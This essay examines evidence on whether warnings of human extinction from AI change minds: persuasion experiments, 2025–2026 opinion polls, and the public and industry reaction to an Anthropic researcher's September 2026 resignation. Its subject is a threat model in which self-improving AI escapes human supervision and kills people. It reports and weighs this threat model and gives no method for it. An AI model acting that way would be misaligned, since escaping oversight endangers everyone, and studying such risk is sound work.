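Some earlier studies of extinction messages appeared much more encouraging to campaigners. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit that tries to raise awareness of extinction risks, was among the first to run them. It showed American and Dutch participants news articles or videos about AI, and asked them before and afterwards what might cause human extinction. People who have just watched a video about AI will naturally have AI in mind when asked again, so a change in their answers may not reflect a change in their beliefs.

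Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, later ran a pilot study of 100 Americans. Twenty were his friends and relatives, and he recruited the other 80 through Prolific for $125.71. Each of them read one of four short texts, chosen at random:

- a summary of experts' fears about AI;
- an explanation of why AI systems might take their goals too literally and seek resources;
- an analogy about superintelligence;
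- a story in which people gradually lose control.

Participants took about three minutes on average to read the text. Afterwards, 79% said it had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks, including 21% who were much more concerned, and about 80% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation.

Wilson concludes that public outreach is "highly tractable", but his study can't support that. He didn't ask people how concerned they were before they read the text, only afterwards how it had changed them, which invites polite participants to report some change. He also had no comparison group that read about something else, so nobody knows how many people would have said the same after an article about AI and schoolwork, for example.

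He also misreads one of his statistics. He reports a "moderate impact" on concern, based on a value of 0.228 for a measure called Cohen's f:

f = standard deviation of the group averages / standard deviation within the groups.

The statistic f measures how much the four texts differed from each other in their effect, so it would be zero if all four had terrified everyone equally. The differences were small enough that they could be due to chance (p = 0.179), so the apparent success of the story about gradual loss of control is uncertain.

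*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) used a better design on an audience that was harder to persuade. Field emailed 1,090 people who worked on or studied AI, and 111 replied. Each rated nine statements, such as that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are "generally overstated", before and after reading one of four randomly assigned texts. Three were an excerpt from the computer scientist Stuart Russell on alignment, Joy's 2000 essay, and a vivid near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, a Wired article about malicious use of AI, served as a comparison because it avoided existential risk.

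The experts' views moved slightly towards concern, but the shift was too weak to establish that the readings had any effect. Specialists may be hard to persuade, or the study may have had too few of them to detect an effect. With about 28 people per reading and such varied opinions, chance alone would typically make two groups' final ratings differ by about 0.3 points on the five-point scale, which is as large as the whole effect that Hoes and Gilardi found with thousands of people. Comparing each expert's answers before and after the reading reduces this problem but does not remove it.

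The sample may also be unusual. Nine in ten of the people Field contacted didn't reply, and most of the AI safety researchers who did came from the Cambridge fellowship where he was working. His results don't show that the arguments fail to persuade experts.

### A talk at Harvard and a debate in Toronto

Reading five headlines alone on a screen is very different from spending an hour in person with a speaker who believes what he says. On 11 March 2026 Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin had collected objections from colleagues and AI safety researchers. He asked, for example, whether language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing.

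Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report an anonymous survey of the event's audience. Respondents chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming companies developed AI largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both before and after the event.

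The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, or from 50% to 70% using the midpoint of each range, but the average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median is the answer of the 45th of the 89 people in order of pessimism. If that person was near the boundary between two ranges, a few people crossing 60% would be enough to move the median by 20 points. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same range before and after, 29 chose a higher one and 6 a lower one.

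Kestin and Soares support the result with a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1. It compares two explanations of the 35 answers that changed. In one, each change was equally likely to be upward or downward. In the other, the probability of an upward change was 29/35, the proportion that actually occurred:

(29/35)²⁹ × (6/35)⁶ / (1/2)³⁵ ≈ 3,734.

The ratio makes it very unlikely that the upward changes were due to chance, but it would be just as high if people had raised their answers to please the speaker.

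There was no control group. Ideally the organisers would have taken more sign-ups than the hall could hold, picked attendees at random, and sent the same two surveys to the people who missed out. Without a control group, it is hard to separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of answering twice, the mood of the room, or respondents' feeling that they should have learned something from a lecture. Kestin and Soares point out that anonymity reduces the pressure to agree, but people may still want their views to match those of the audience they just sat among.

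Forty people filled in only the first survey, and people who dislike a message tend to leave. If some of the forty left unconvinced, the results from the 89 who stayed to the end would overstate how persuasive the talk was.

The audience had chosen to attend an evening event about a book with an alarming title, and most were already worried. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 96% agreed afterwards. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 70% of American voters agreed with the same statement, and only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did in a 2024 survey. The hour-long talk made this audience somewhat more worried, but it might have no effect on people who would not have chosen to attend.

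Soares co-wrote the book under discussion, gave the talk and co-wrote the study, so he had an interest in finding that the talk persuaded people. Kestin was also on stage. They publish their questions and describe most of these limits themselves, so there is no reason to think they hid anything. But an independent team should repeat the study before anyone relies on it.

The most interesting result concerns how much people already knew.

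| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered their estimate | Average change, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers changed their views most, while the two experts who changed their minds became less worried. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to follow up the objections Kestin raised, but they acknowledge that two people are far too few to establish this. Among the rest of the audience, newcomers could have changed more simply because people who have heard an argument many times have little left to learn from it. The survey also asked about familiarity only after the event, when people who felt they had learned a lot may have decided that they had known less than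 they thought.

Newcomers also became more confident in their estimates, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. Kestin and Soares take the link between higher estimates and higher confidence as a sign that people had really changed their beliefs, but it could equally be a sign of overconfidence. In Gowers's terms, newcomers had just heard the standard answers to their first-layer objections, but in an hour they had little time to hear the sceptics' replies to those answers. They might become less sure after hearing a different speaker.

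At the Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023, Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark, the president of FLI, argued for the motion that AI research and development "poses an existential threat", and Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against it. The share of the audience that agreed with the motion fell from 67% before the debate to 64% afterwards. LeCun and Mitchell won because Munk Debates awards victory to the side that gains support.

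A net change of three points doesn't show how many people switched sides. If 15% of the audience had switched to LeCun's side and 12% to Bengio's, the totals would have been the same as if only 3% had switched, all to LeCun's. The Harvard survey could distinguish these cases because it matched each person's two answers.

Two events are too few to show that the case for extinction risk gains support when presented alone and loses it when opponents can reply. The Toronto audience voted yes or no, so the vote would have missed someone going from 90% sure to 60% sure. The debate also took place almost three years before the other event, with different speakers and much weaker AI systems. The two events do suggest that most people who come to hear about extinction from AI leave with roughly the opinion they brought, whichever way the rest move.

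### Why the results seem to clash

The studies measure different things. Read on their own, Wilson's pilot and the Harvard study make warnings of extinction look very persuasive, while the two message tests make them look ineffective.

| Study | Comparison | Outcome measured | Result for extinction messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Random groups, one without headlines | Ratings of what AI can do, how likely and how serious | AI seems slightly more capable of catastrophe |
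| Wilson | Four texts, no untreated group | Concern, as people describe their own change | 79% say they are more concerned |
| Field | Four readings, one of them neutral | Experts' agreement with nine statements | No clear effect |
| Kestin and Soares | The same people before and after | Probability of extinction or severe disempowerment | Average up from 50.5% to 56.9% |
| Munk Debate | The audience before and after | Yes or no to "existential threat" | Agreement down from 67% to 64% |
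| Trippenbach and colleagues | 18 messages against each other | Ranking | Last of six themes |
| Social Change Lab | Several harms from AI | Willingness to act | Lowest score, 14 out of 100 |

One person with consistent views could produce most of these results. A woman who thinks AI has a 3% chance of causing extinction might read a good article about it and raise her estimate to 15%. She would then rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, tell Wilson that she was more concerned, and move up one range in the Harvard survey. But if she works in accounts and has heard that her employer is buying AI software, she might still find the message about jobs more compelling. When asked what she'd be willing to do, she might think of a data centre proposed near her town, because she could go to the planning meeting and can't think of anything similar to do about extinction.

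Witte's model of fear appeals would predict her last answer from someone who sees a serious threat and nothing useful to do about it. The experiments don't prove this explanation. To test it, researchers would have to measure belief, concern, ranking and action in the same people, and give some of them a practical way to reduce the risk along with the warning. Those people should become much more willing to act if the lack of anything useful to do was holding them back. Otherwise, the obstacle is probably the danger itself, which may be too unfamiliar or too distant for most people to do anything about.

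A warning that changes people's beliefs can be worthwhile even if most of them don't act on it. A government might respond to a few informed people, or an engineer might change jobs. Measures of belief matter more for finding out whether the public can take in the idea of extinction, while willingness to act matters more for organizing protests.

Most of the people who ran these studies had some stake in the results. Hoes and Gilardi, academics with no evident connection to either side, are the exception. Wilson and Soares want the warnings to work. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that the risk is real, so they had no reason to embarrass those who warn of it. But they also argue in their paper, on psychological grounds, that extinction messages would fail, and they chose the messages used to test that claim. Other researchers could easily repeat the test with extinction messages written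 by MIRI or ControlAI, whose staff presumably believe they can write more effective ones.

### Lasting effects, costly action and distress

All these studies measured people's reactions on the day they saw the messages, or soon after. A rating that rises by a quarter of a point after five headlines may fall back within days, or it may rise further if people keep seeing such headlines. To find out, researchers would have to question the same people again several months later.

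Internet searches offer a rough substitute. Trippenbach and colleagues tracked worldwide Google searches for "AI extinction" between August 2021 and September 2025. Searches peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement, and the international AI summit at Bletchley Park that November had little effect on them. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported the suicide of a California teenager who had confided in a chatbot. These results suggest that interest in extinction fades quickly. However, people can keep worrying about extinction without searching for it, and the data end a year before the resignation at Anthropic.

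The studies also asked for little effort, in most cases even less than the minute it takes to sign a petition. Hoes and Gilardi included questions about signing a petition in their early experiments, but their article concentrates on capability, likelihood and impact. Nobody measured whether participants gave up money, attended a meeting or changed how they voted. The tree-planting task in the climate experiments suggests that signing a petition may not reliably predict harder actions. Similarly, Manifund's page for the Social Change Lab project lists, as one way the project could fail, that messages which succeed in a controlled setting don't mobilise people outside it.

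These studies did not measure distress, which is their biggest omission for anyone who wants to discuss extinction calmly. Two people in the Harvard survey could both have raised their estimate from 50% to 70%, one with interest and the other with dread, and the survey would have recorded the same change. The studies also did not test whether people could explain the argument afterwards or say what evidence would change their minds, so a higher estimate does not show how well someone understood the subject.

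The experiments didn't vary the speaker. People might well react differently to the same sentence from a chief executive, a university professor and an employee who has just resigned. Researchers could easily test this by changing only the name above the message.

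## What opinion polls show about belief in extinction from AI

In autumn 2026, 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, 33% saw a high risk that it would cause human extinction, and 17% thought it would almost certainly destroy humanity. Pollsters gathered these figures within about a month, soon after a resignation at Anthropic put extinction in the news. The figures can all be true because each pollster asked a different question.

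The 73% comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The 33% comes from a poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The 17% comes from a poll by the research firm Public First for Politico, described in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). In the same weeks, YouGov polled for CBS News and Ipsos polled for Reuters about harm from AI more generally. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the YouGov poll, and The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent* reports the Ipsos poll.

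Two earlier polls did ask about the end of humanity. YouGov ran one for Yahoo News in October 2025, according to Android Central. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) presents the other, by the magazine The Argument.

| Poll | US sample | What people judged | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | 1,770 adults | "AI will destroy humanity" | Degrees of likelihood | 53% very or somewhat likely |
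| The Argument, 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Humanity going extinct because of AI | Likely or not | 27% likely |
| Politico/Public First, 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | Advanced AI someday destroying humanity | From almost certain to very small or no risk | 17% almost certain, 20% significant risk, 26% moderate risk |
| CBS/YouGov, 16–18 September 2026 | 2,051 adults | AI models acting on their own to harm people | Degrees of worry | Most worry |
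| Reuters/Ipsos, to 20 September 2026 | 1,277 adults | AI companies doing too little to prevent serious harm to society | Worried or not | 73% worry |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, published 30 September 2026 | Adults nationwide | Future AI systems potentially threatening human survival | Very, somewhat, not so or not at all concerned | 38% very, 35% somewhat |
| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos, 9–13 October 2026 | 2,545 adults | Human extinction due to the growth of AI | Levels of risk | 33% high risk |

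Public First also polled more than 2,000 people in each of Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. According to the Ukrainian outlet IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), between 55% and 65% of people in each of the six countries saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. On average 12% chose the most extreme answer, that it was almost certain to do so. The American figure was 17%, so the average for the other five countries must have been about 11%.

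### Why the percentages differ

In a hypothetical group of 100 adults, 17 think extinction from AI is almost certain. Another 16 put the chance at 30%, which they would call a high risk, and 40 put it at 5%, which is enough to concern them. The other 27 think the chance is negligible or have no opinion. If a pollster asks them whether extinction is almost certain, 17 say yes. If she asks whether the risk is high, 33 say yes, and if she asks whether they are concerned, 73 do.

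The 30% and the 5% are invented, but they show that the three results don't conflict. The median person in this imaginary public puts the risk at only 5%. In the survey by Coleman and colleagues, the median American also gave 5%, but for extinction from any cause this century.

Journalists can get a similar spread from a single poll. Using Politico's, they can report that 17%, 37% or 63% of Americans fear destruction by AI, depending on whether they count the top answer, the top two or the top three. Landymore (2026) counted all three in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, but someone who sees a moderate risk may not be terrified.

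The word "concerned" also combines how likely people think an outcome is with how bad it would be. A mother may be very concerned about a 1% chance that her child has meningitis. Quinnipiac's phrase "could potentially" makes it even easier to say yes, because people only have to accept that a threat is possible.

Politico's question had no deadline. If a woman thinks AI has a 0.5% chance of destroying humanity each year, then over n years

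P(destruction) = 1 − 0.995ⁿ,

which is about 5% over ten years and 92% over 500. She could honestly answer "almost certain" and still expect to die of old age.

"Likely" is an even looser word. In 2023 YouGov asked Americans about nine possible causes of human extinction, and 70% called nuclear weapons a likely cause, 44% AI and 25% an alien invasion. At least 14% must have called both nuclear weapons and AI likely, because the two figures add up to 114%. If "likely" means a chance above 50%, those people contradicted themselves, because two separate causes can't each have a more than even chance of ending humanity, unless they had in mind an AI launching nuclear weapons. Many respondents probably use "likely" to mean that they can imagine something happening.

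Polls can make belief in extinction from AI look much less common when they ask people to choose between dangers. In April 2023, 46% of Americans told YouGov that they were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. The same month, Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,444 Americans to name the single most likely cause of extinction. Only 4% named AI, and 42% named nuclear war.

The polls in the table therefore can't be read as a trend. If they could, belief in extinction would have fallen from 53% to 27% by June 2026, more than doubled to 63% by mid-September, and then nearly halved in a month. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), an essay on a personal blog, makes a version of this mistake when it cites the 53% and the 63%, which come from questions with different wordings and answer scales, and concludes that belief "rose on cue" in September.

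### Whether opinion moved in September 2026

Polls can show a change in opinion only if they repeat a question in the same words, and Our World in Data notes that such data on AI is rare. The most useful series begins with YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), which found that 46% were concerned in April 2023 and 43% that November. MarketingProfs reports that the figure was 36% by the end of 2024, even though AI had become much more capable. Concern then rose between March and June 2025, according to YouGov.

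YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who worry about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. The rise among liberals is a real change in opinion about extinction, but it took place over three years, and the resignation may have had little to do with it.

The questions that pollsters repeated around September were about AI in general. Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August. If the August sample was about the same size, the margin of error on that difference is about four points, so the rise may be due to chance. Public attention did increase, since 69% said they had followed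 the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

YouGov's reports more strongly suggest that opinion is changing. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes growing concern in the United States, and *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* describes the same trend in Britain after the week of warnings.

These findings may not conflict, because general questions about AI can miss large changes in what people expect from it. In March 2025, 54% of Americans told YouGov (2025) that advances in AI made them feel cautious, and 47% that they felt concerned. YouGov (2026) got the same figures a year later. Over nearly the same period, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70%. Someone who already thought AI was harmful could likewise start to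 fear extinction in September without changing their answer to Quinnipiac's question about harm and good.

Concern about extinction probably rose somewhat after the resignation, but measuring the increase would require a poll that asked the same extinction question just before and just after it. The public had already heard the idea. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reported that 61% believed AI could threaten civilisation.

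Earlier warnings coincided with a clear change in British opinion. In 2016, only 5% of Britons included robots or AI when YouGov asked them to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023) found a 10-point rise in a little over a year, around the time of the Center for AI Safety's statement. Many Britons also used ChatGPT for the first time in that period, so the statement may not have caused the rise.

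### Extinction compared with jobs, hacking and misuse

More people expect other harms from AI than expect extinction. In the ABC poll, 33% saw a high risk of extinction, while 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems and 65% that it would eliminate many jobs. 62% saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions, and 54% of greater economic inequality. These figures measure how likely people think each harm is, and someone who thinks hacking is more likely than extinction may still fear extinction more.

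The pattern was similar before September. Early in 2026, 41% of Americans told YouGov that they were concerned that some technology would end the human race, compared with 84% who were concerned about its effect on misinformation and 83% about privacy. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) covers a Chapman University survey from that spring, in which AI harming the political process ranked third and AI hurting the economy seventh. No fear of AI had made the top ten before. The other AI fears in the top 25 concerned the environment, work and relationships. All of these fears are about changes to ordinary life, which fits the poor performance of extinction warnings in the message tests, although people could only rank the fears that the survey offered them.

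Americans also worry more about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. Quinnipiac found that 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS found the same ranking of the two concerns. MIRI warns about loss of control, which is the less common fear. People who mainly fear misuse may want to know who will have access to a powerful system.

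### Differences between the parties

The gap between Democrats and Republicans depends on the question. In Politico's poll, 17% of Donald Trump's voters and 17% of Kamala Harris's thought that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. About 60% of Trump's voters and 70% of Harris's saw at least a moderate risk. The gap was wider in the ABC poll, where 40% of Democrats, 34% of independents and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. It was wider still when YouGov asked about the risks of AI in general, which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called very serious.

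CBS reported that views did not closely follow party, and Clearer Thinking found no significant effect of politics on overall concern about AI in data from October 2025. The political gap may have grown since then. Trump has called the warnings a hoax, which gives his supporters a reason to reject them. But the share of conservatives who were concerned about extinction had hardly changed since 2023, and most of the change was among liberals.

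Critch and Krueger feared that people would start to guess a speaker's party from their estimate of the risk. Such guesses would still often be wrong. If Democrats, independents and Republicans were equally numerous, then by ABC's figures 41% of the people who see a high risk of extinction would be Democrats, 35% independents and 24% Republicans.

### Slowing and stopping

More people want to slow AI down than to stop it. Quinnipiac offered four options for what American companies should do, and 47% chose slowing down, while 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. Politico asked people to choose between pausing and continuing, and 48% wanted to pause and 31% to continue. Some of that 48% would presumably have preferred a slowdown if Politico had offered one. The results were similar in the other five countries, with support for a pause between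 45% and 51% across all six.

CBS found that very few Americans would stop AI completely, because most expected it to bring medical and scientific discoveries and thought the country had to compete. The 30% of Quinnipiac respondents who came closest to MIRI's position still chose an option that would allow development to resume after an evaluation.

People's views about competition are harder to reconcile. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% said developing AI safely was more important than staying ahead of other countries, and 55% thought slowing down would be good, compared with 13% who thought it would be bad. Yet most people told CBS that the United States must develop AI faster than China. These views are consistent if China slows down too, so support for a slowdown may depend on whether people think other countries would join it.

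### Saying extinction is likely and living as before

In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters said that extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Jain reports that 25% of voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI as a top-two issue, which leaves about 2% who thought it likely and named AI. Most of the voters who named AI therefore did not expect it to cause extinction, and were presumably concerned about something else, such as jobs.

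SmarterArticles lists other signs of the gap. In the Yahoo poll, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. In February 2026, about 300 people marched past AI companies' offices in London, which the organisers called the largest protest yet about AI safety. Gallup's list of 16 national worries in March 2026 did not include AI.

Some of this evidence is weak. Gallup chose the 16 categories, so the absence of AI reflects Gallup's judgement more than the public's. The march took place months before the September warnings, and in a different country from the Yahoo poll. People can also fear AI and still use a chatbot, because one person giving it up makes no noticeable difference to the danger. In the ABC poll, 57% called AI bad for society, while 50% called it good for them personally.

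Why so few people rank AI as a top issue still needs explaining. People may answer that extinction is "likely" without having thought about it or connected it to anything else. Or they may believe it but think that nothing they could do would help (low efficacy).

They may also be reasonably resigned. Suppose a man with 40 years left to live could lower the risk of extinction by one in a billion by campaigning. His expected gain is a billionth of 40 years, or about 1.3 seconds of life. If he counts only his own survival, he would be sensible to spend the time with his children instead. But the campaign saves about eight lives in expectation if he counts all 8.3 billion people, which makes staying at home much harder to justify.

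Researchers could distinguish these explanations by following the same people over time. They should first ask each person how likely extinction is and when it would happen, because someone who expects it in 500 years doesn't need to change anything now.

| Test | If belief is shallow | If efficacy is low | If people are reasonably resigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask again a month later in different words | Many answers change | Answers stay much the same | Answers stay much the same |
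| Ask about private plans, such as saving for retirement | Plans are unrelated to the belief | Believers plan for a shorter future | Believers plan for a shorter future |
| Show good evidence that an action would help | Little changes | More people act | Little changes unless the action is cheap |
| Offer a pledge that binds only if a million others join | Few believers sign | Believers sign if they think a million people could succeed | Many believers sign |

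Private plans are especially useful evidence of belief because people can change them even if they have no influence over AI. Someone who says she expects everyone to die within ten years, but keeps paying into a pension she can't touch for 30, may not really expect it. Habit or an automatic payment could also explain her behaviour.

The evidence suggests that much of the belief is shallow. The share who call the end of humanity likely varies between 27% and 53%, which would be surprising if most people had a settled opinion. But ignorance does not fully explain the belief. In late 2024, 49% of Americans who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of the whole sample. Frequent users of AI worry less, according to Marketplace, but perhaps only because enthusiasts use it more.

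Polls also offer some evidence of low efficacy, since many people distrust those who could act on the risk. Even before September, most Americans told CBS News that they doubted government policy would ensure the appropriate use of AI. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and in ABC's poll, 49% trusted neither party to handle AI.

People may do more where they have more influence. In the ABC poll, 72% opposed a new data centre in their own community. But most of them were probably thinking about noise and electricity bills, so this doesn't prove that people who fear extinction would campaign if they had a similar opportunity.

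## September 2026: a resignation at Anthropic and the public alarm

On the evening of 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from enormous amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*, his thread drew more than 170 million views. That is nearly a hundred times as many as the SciShow episode that ControlAI had sponsored.

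### What Coxon and Hubinger wrote

The most quoted sentence came in a separate post in the thread, where Coxon wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Zeteo showed that post with 24.1 million views, so many people who saw the opening of the thread probably learned about the extinction claim from the news. Coxon added that many executives and senior researchers speak carefully to the press but express fear in private.

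Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the same night that Coxon was correct. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". His post had 37.2 million views by 10 September. Samuel Marks, who works at Anthropic on supervising very capable AI systems, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

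Coxon and Hubinger used different deadlines. The end of the decade was a little over four years away, while Hubinger's figure covered the ten years to 2036. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* merged the two, reporting a warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade". If a 10% risk over ten years were spread evenly, the yearly risk r would satisfy

(1 − r)¹⁰ = 0.9,

so r would be about 1%, and the risk by the end of 2030 about 4%. Hubinger may not think the risk is spread evenly, so 4% isn't his estimate. But he did not say "10% by 2030", which is what a reader who combined the two posts would have concluded.

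Neither man thought existing AI could kill everyone. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that Coxon told CNN's Anderson Cooper, "Right now there's no risk of extinction," because current models could not outsmart humanity, though they could hack into infrastructure. Hubinger made the same qualification. Both feared a later system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it. Coxon thought this might come soon, and told WIRED that his colleagues at Anthropic called the next year or two "crunch time".

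### Reception by the press, politicians and the public

The Wall Street Journal had the story before Coxon posted it, and he appeared on CNN and Fox News within two days. Some journalists who had heard such warnings before made jokes. The New Republic's *Anthropic Insiders Casually Admit AI Could "Kill All Humans"* was subtitled "Fun!", and Gizmodo suggested that Coxon's sentence would sound best told beside a campfire with a flashlight under the speaker's chin. Others tried to explain the argument. *How AI 'Could kill us all'*, in Tom's Guide, whose writer's mother had texted her to ask about it, explained that a dangerous AI need not be conscious or hate anyone, and that no current system had shown all the abilities the extinction scenario requires.

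On late-night television, Jimmy Kimmel wondered why people weren't taking the danger more seriously and suggested that "it's too much for us to wrap our heads around". Some people did look for the reasons behind the claim. Views of Wikipedia's article on existential risk from AI rose more than tenfold, to a record, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. Soares's publisher told him that his book sold more copies on the Wednesday than it usually did in a week.

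Politicians in both American parties responded quickly. Within about 48 hours, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat who co-chairs a House commission on AI, was watching his daughter play field hockey when two parents asked him what was going on. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

The subject also came up in churches and workplaces. Members of a Bible study group in Miami asked their minister, Christopher Benek, about AI, and one of his worship leaders told him it felt "next level" because it was now everywhere in the press. Erez Kaminski, whose company sells compliance software to makers of medical devices, said that about half of his customers raised worries about AI in calls that week. Over dinner, his staff decided to review all their risk-management systems because they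 were worried about errors such as an injection of the wrong drug.

Investors' reactions are less clear. Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market listing that might value it at $2 trillion, and Axios reports that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a terrible blunder or deliberate fear marketing. Sean Byrnes, an investor who coaches the heads of start-ups, spoke to about a dozen chief executives at an event that Thursday, and none took the threat to humanity seriously. Donors did respond, and Ladish's Palisade Research, which relies mostly on grants, received several individual donations in two days, including one for $40,000.

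### Reception inside the labs

AI developers disagree with each other about the danger, though Coxon's phrase "the people building AI" suggested otherwise. The BBC spoke to people who had worked at companies such as OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind, and some found the warning funny. Mesazhi's *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë*, an Albanian account of the BBC's report, lists "Lol" and "Haaaaaa" among their replies. A former OpenAI employee who had known Coxon there thought his fear was exaggerated because Coxon gave few details and little evidence. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, said there was no real evidence that AI models would inevitably pursue goals that lead to people's deaths.

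Rishub Jain, who spent seven years at DeepMind, gave a different reason for the jokes. He said people in the industry had been discussing the idea that AI would kill everyone for years. Jain had just founded a company that does AI safety research, so he plainly did not think AI was harmless. Laughter inside the labs, like the laughter at the White House, may mean that people find the idea absurd, or only that they have heard it before.

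Other senior staff were worried, though not always about extinction. Hours before Coxon's thread, Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, posted that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that Wednesday, wrote that if people build superintelligence without better alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that "most people could die". According to the AI newsletter Interconnects, a substantial group of frontier lab employees share Coxon's views, though its writer isn't sure they are a majority and thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing. An anonymous survey would show how many staff agree with Coxon much more reliably than replies on X, where people who agree with a colleague have more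 reason to speak up than people who dismiss his views.

### The attacks on Coxon and Marcus's reply

Some commentators on the American right went after Coxon himself. The Daily Wire called him an entry-level employee. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) lists the main grounds for suspicion:

- he had been at Anthropic for less than two months;
- in 2022 he had received a $20,000 scholarship from a foundation linked to Dustin Moskovitz, a billionaire who funds work on AI risk and has invested in Anthropic;
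- three well-known campaigners on AI risk had reposted his announcement within 15 minutes.

Townhall concedes that none of this necessarily disproves what he said.

Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that Coxon told Axios he had been at Anthropic for four months. TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026) says he joined in July, which fits the shorter figure better. On either account he gave up his Anthropic stock, because staff had to stay six months before they owned any of their shares. He kept his shares in OpenAI. The length of his stay also matters little to his main claim, which Hubinger and Marks confirmed while still working at Anthropic.

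The charge about publicity is more serious. On 9 September Bret Baier of Fox News asked Coxon whether he had worked with "any third parties" on coming forward, and he answered "Not at all." Two weeks later the technology publication Pirate Wires reported that a communications firm, DEY. Ideas + Influence, had been working with him. It cited two people who knew of the arrangement and an email in which the firm tried to book him for an interview on the day he spoke to Baier. RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026) points out that the firm represents Yudkowsky and works with MIRI. The firm's clients have also included Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher.

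Coxon had given the Washington Post a narrower denial, saying that he had not worked with any organisation to promote the announcement before he posted it. He acknowledged that about ten people in a group chat had helped spread it. The email is consistent with this denial, since the firm sent it after the post. But if Pirate Wires is right, his answer to Baier was misleading. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel similarly concludes that an organised network, to which Coxon already belonged, orchestrated the publicity, though he thinks Coxon's fear is sincere.

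The psychologist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the AI industry, defended Coxon but rejected his forecast in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). Marcus wrote that people were trying to assassinate Coxon's character, and called it absurd to describe someone with more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI as entry-level. He also believed Coxon's account of the state of mind inside the labs, which Coxon knew first-hand.

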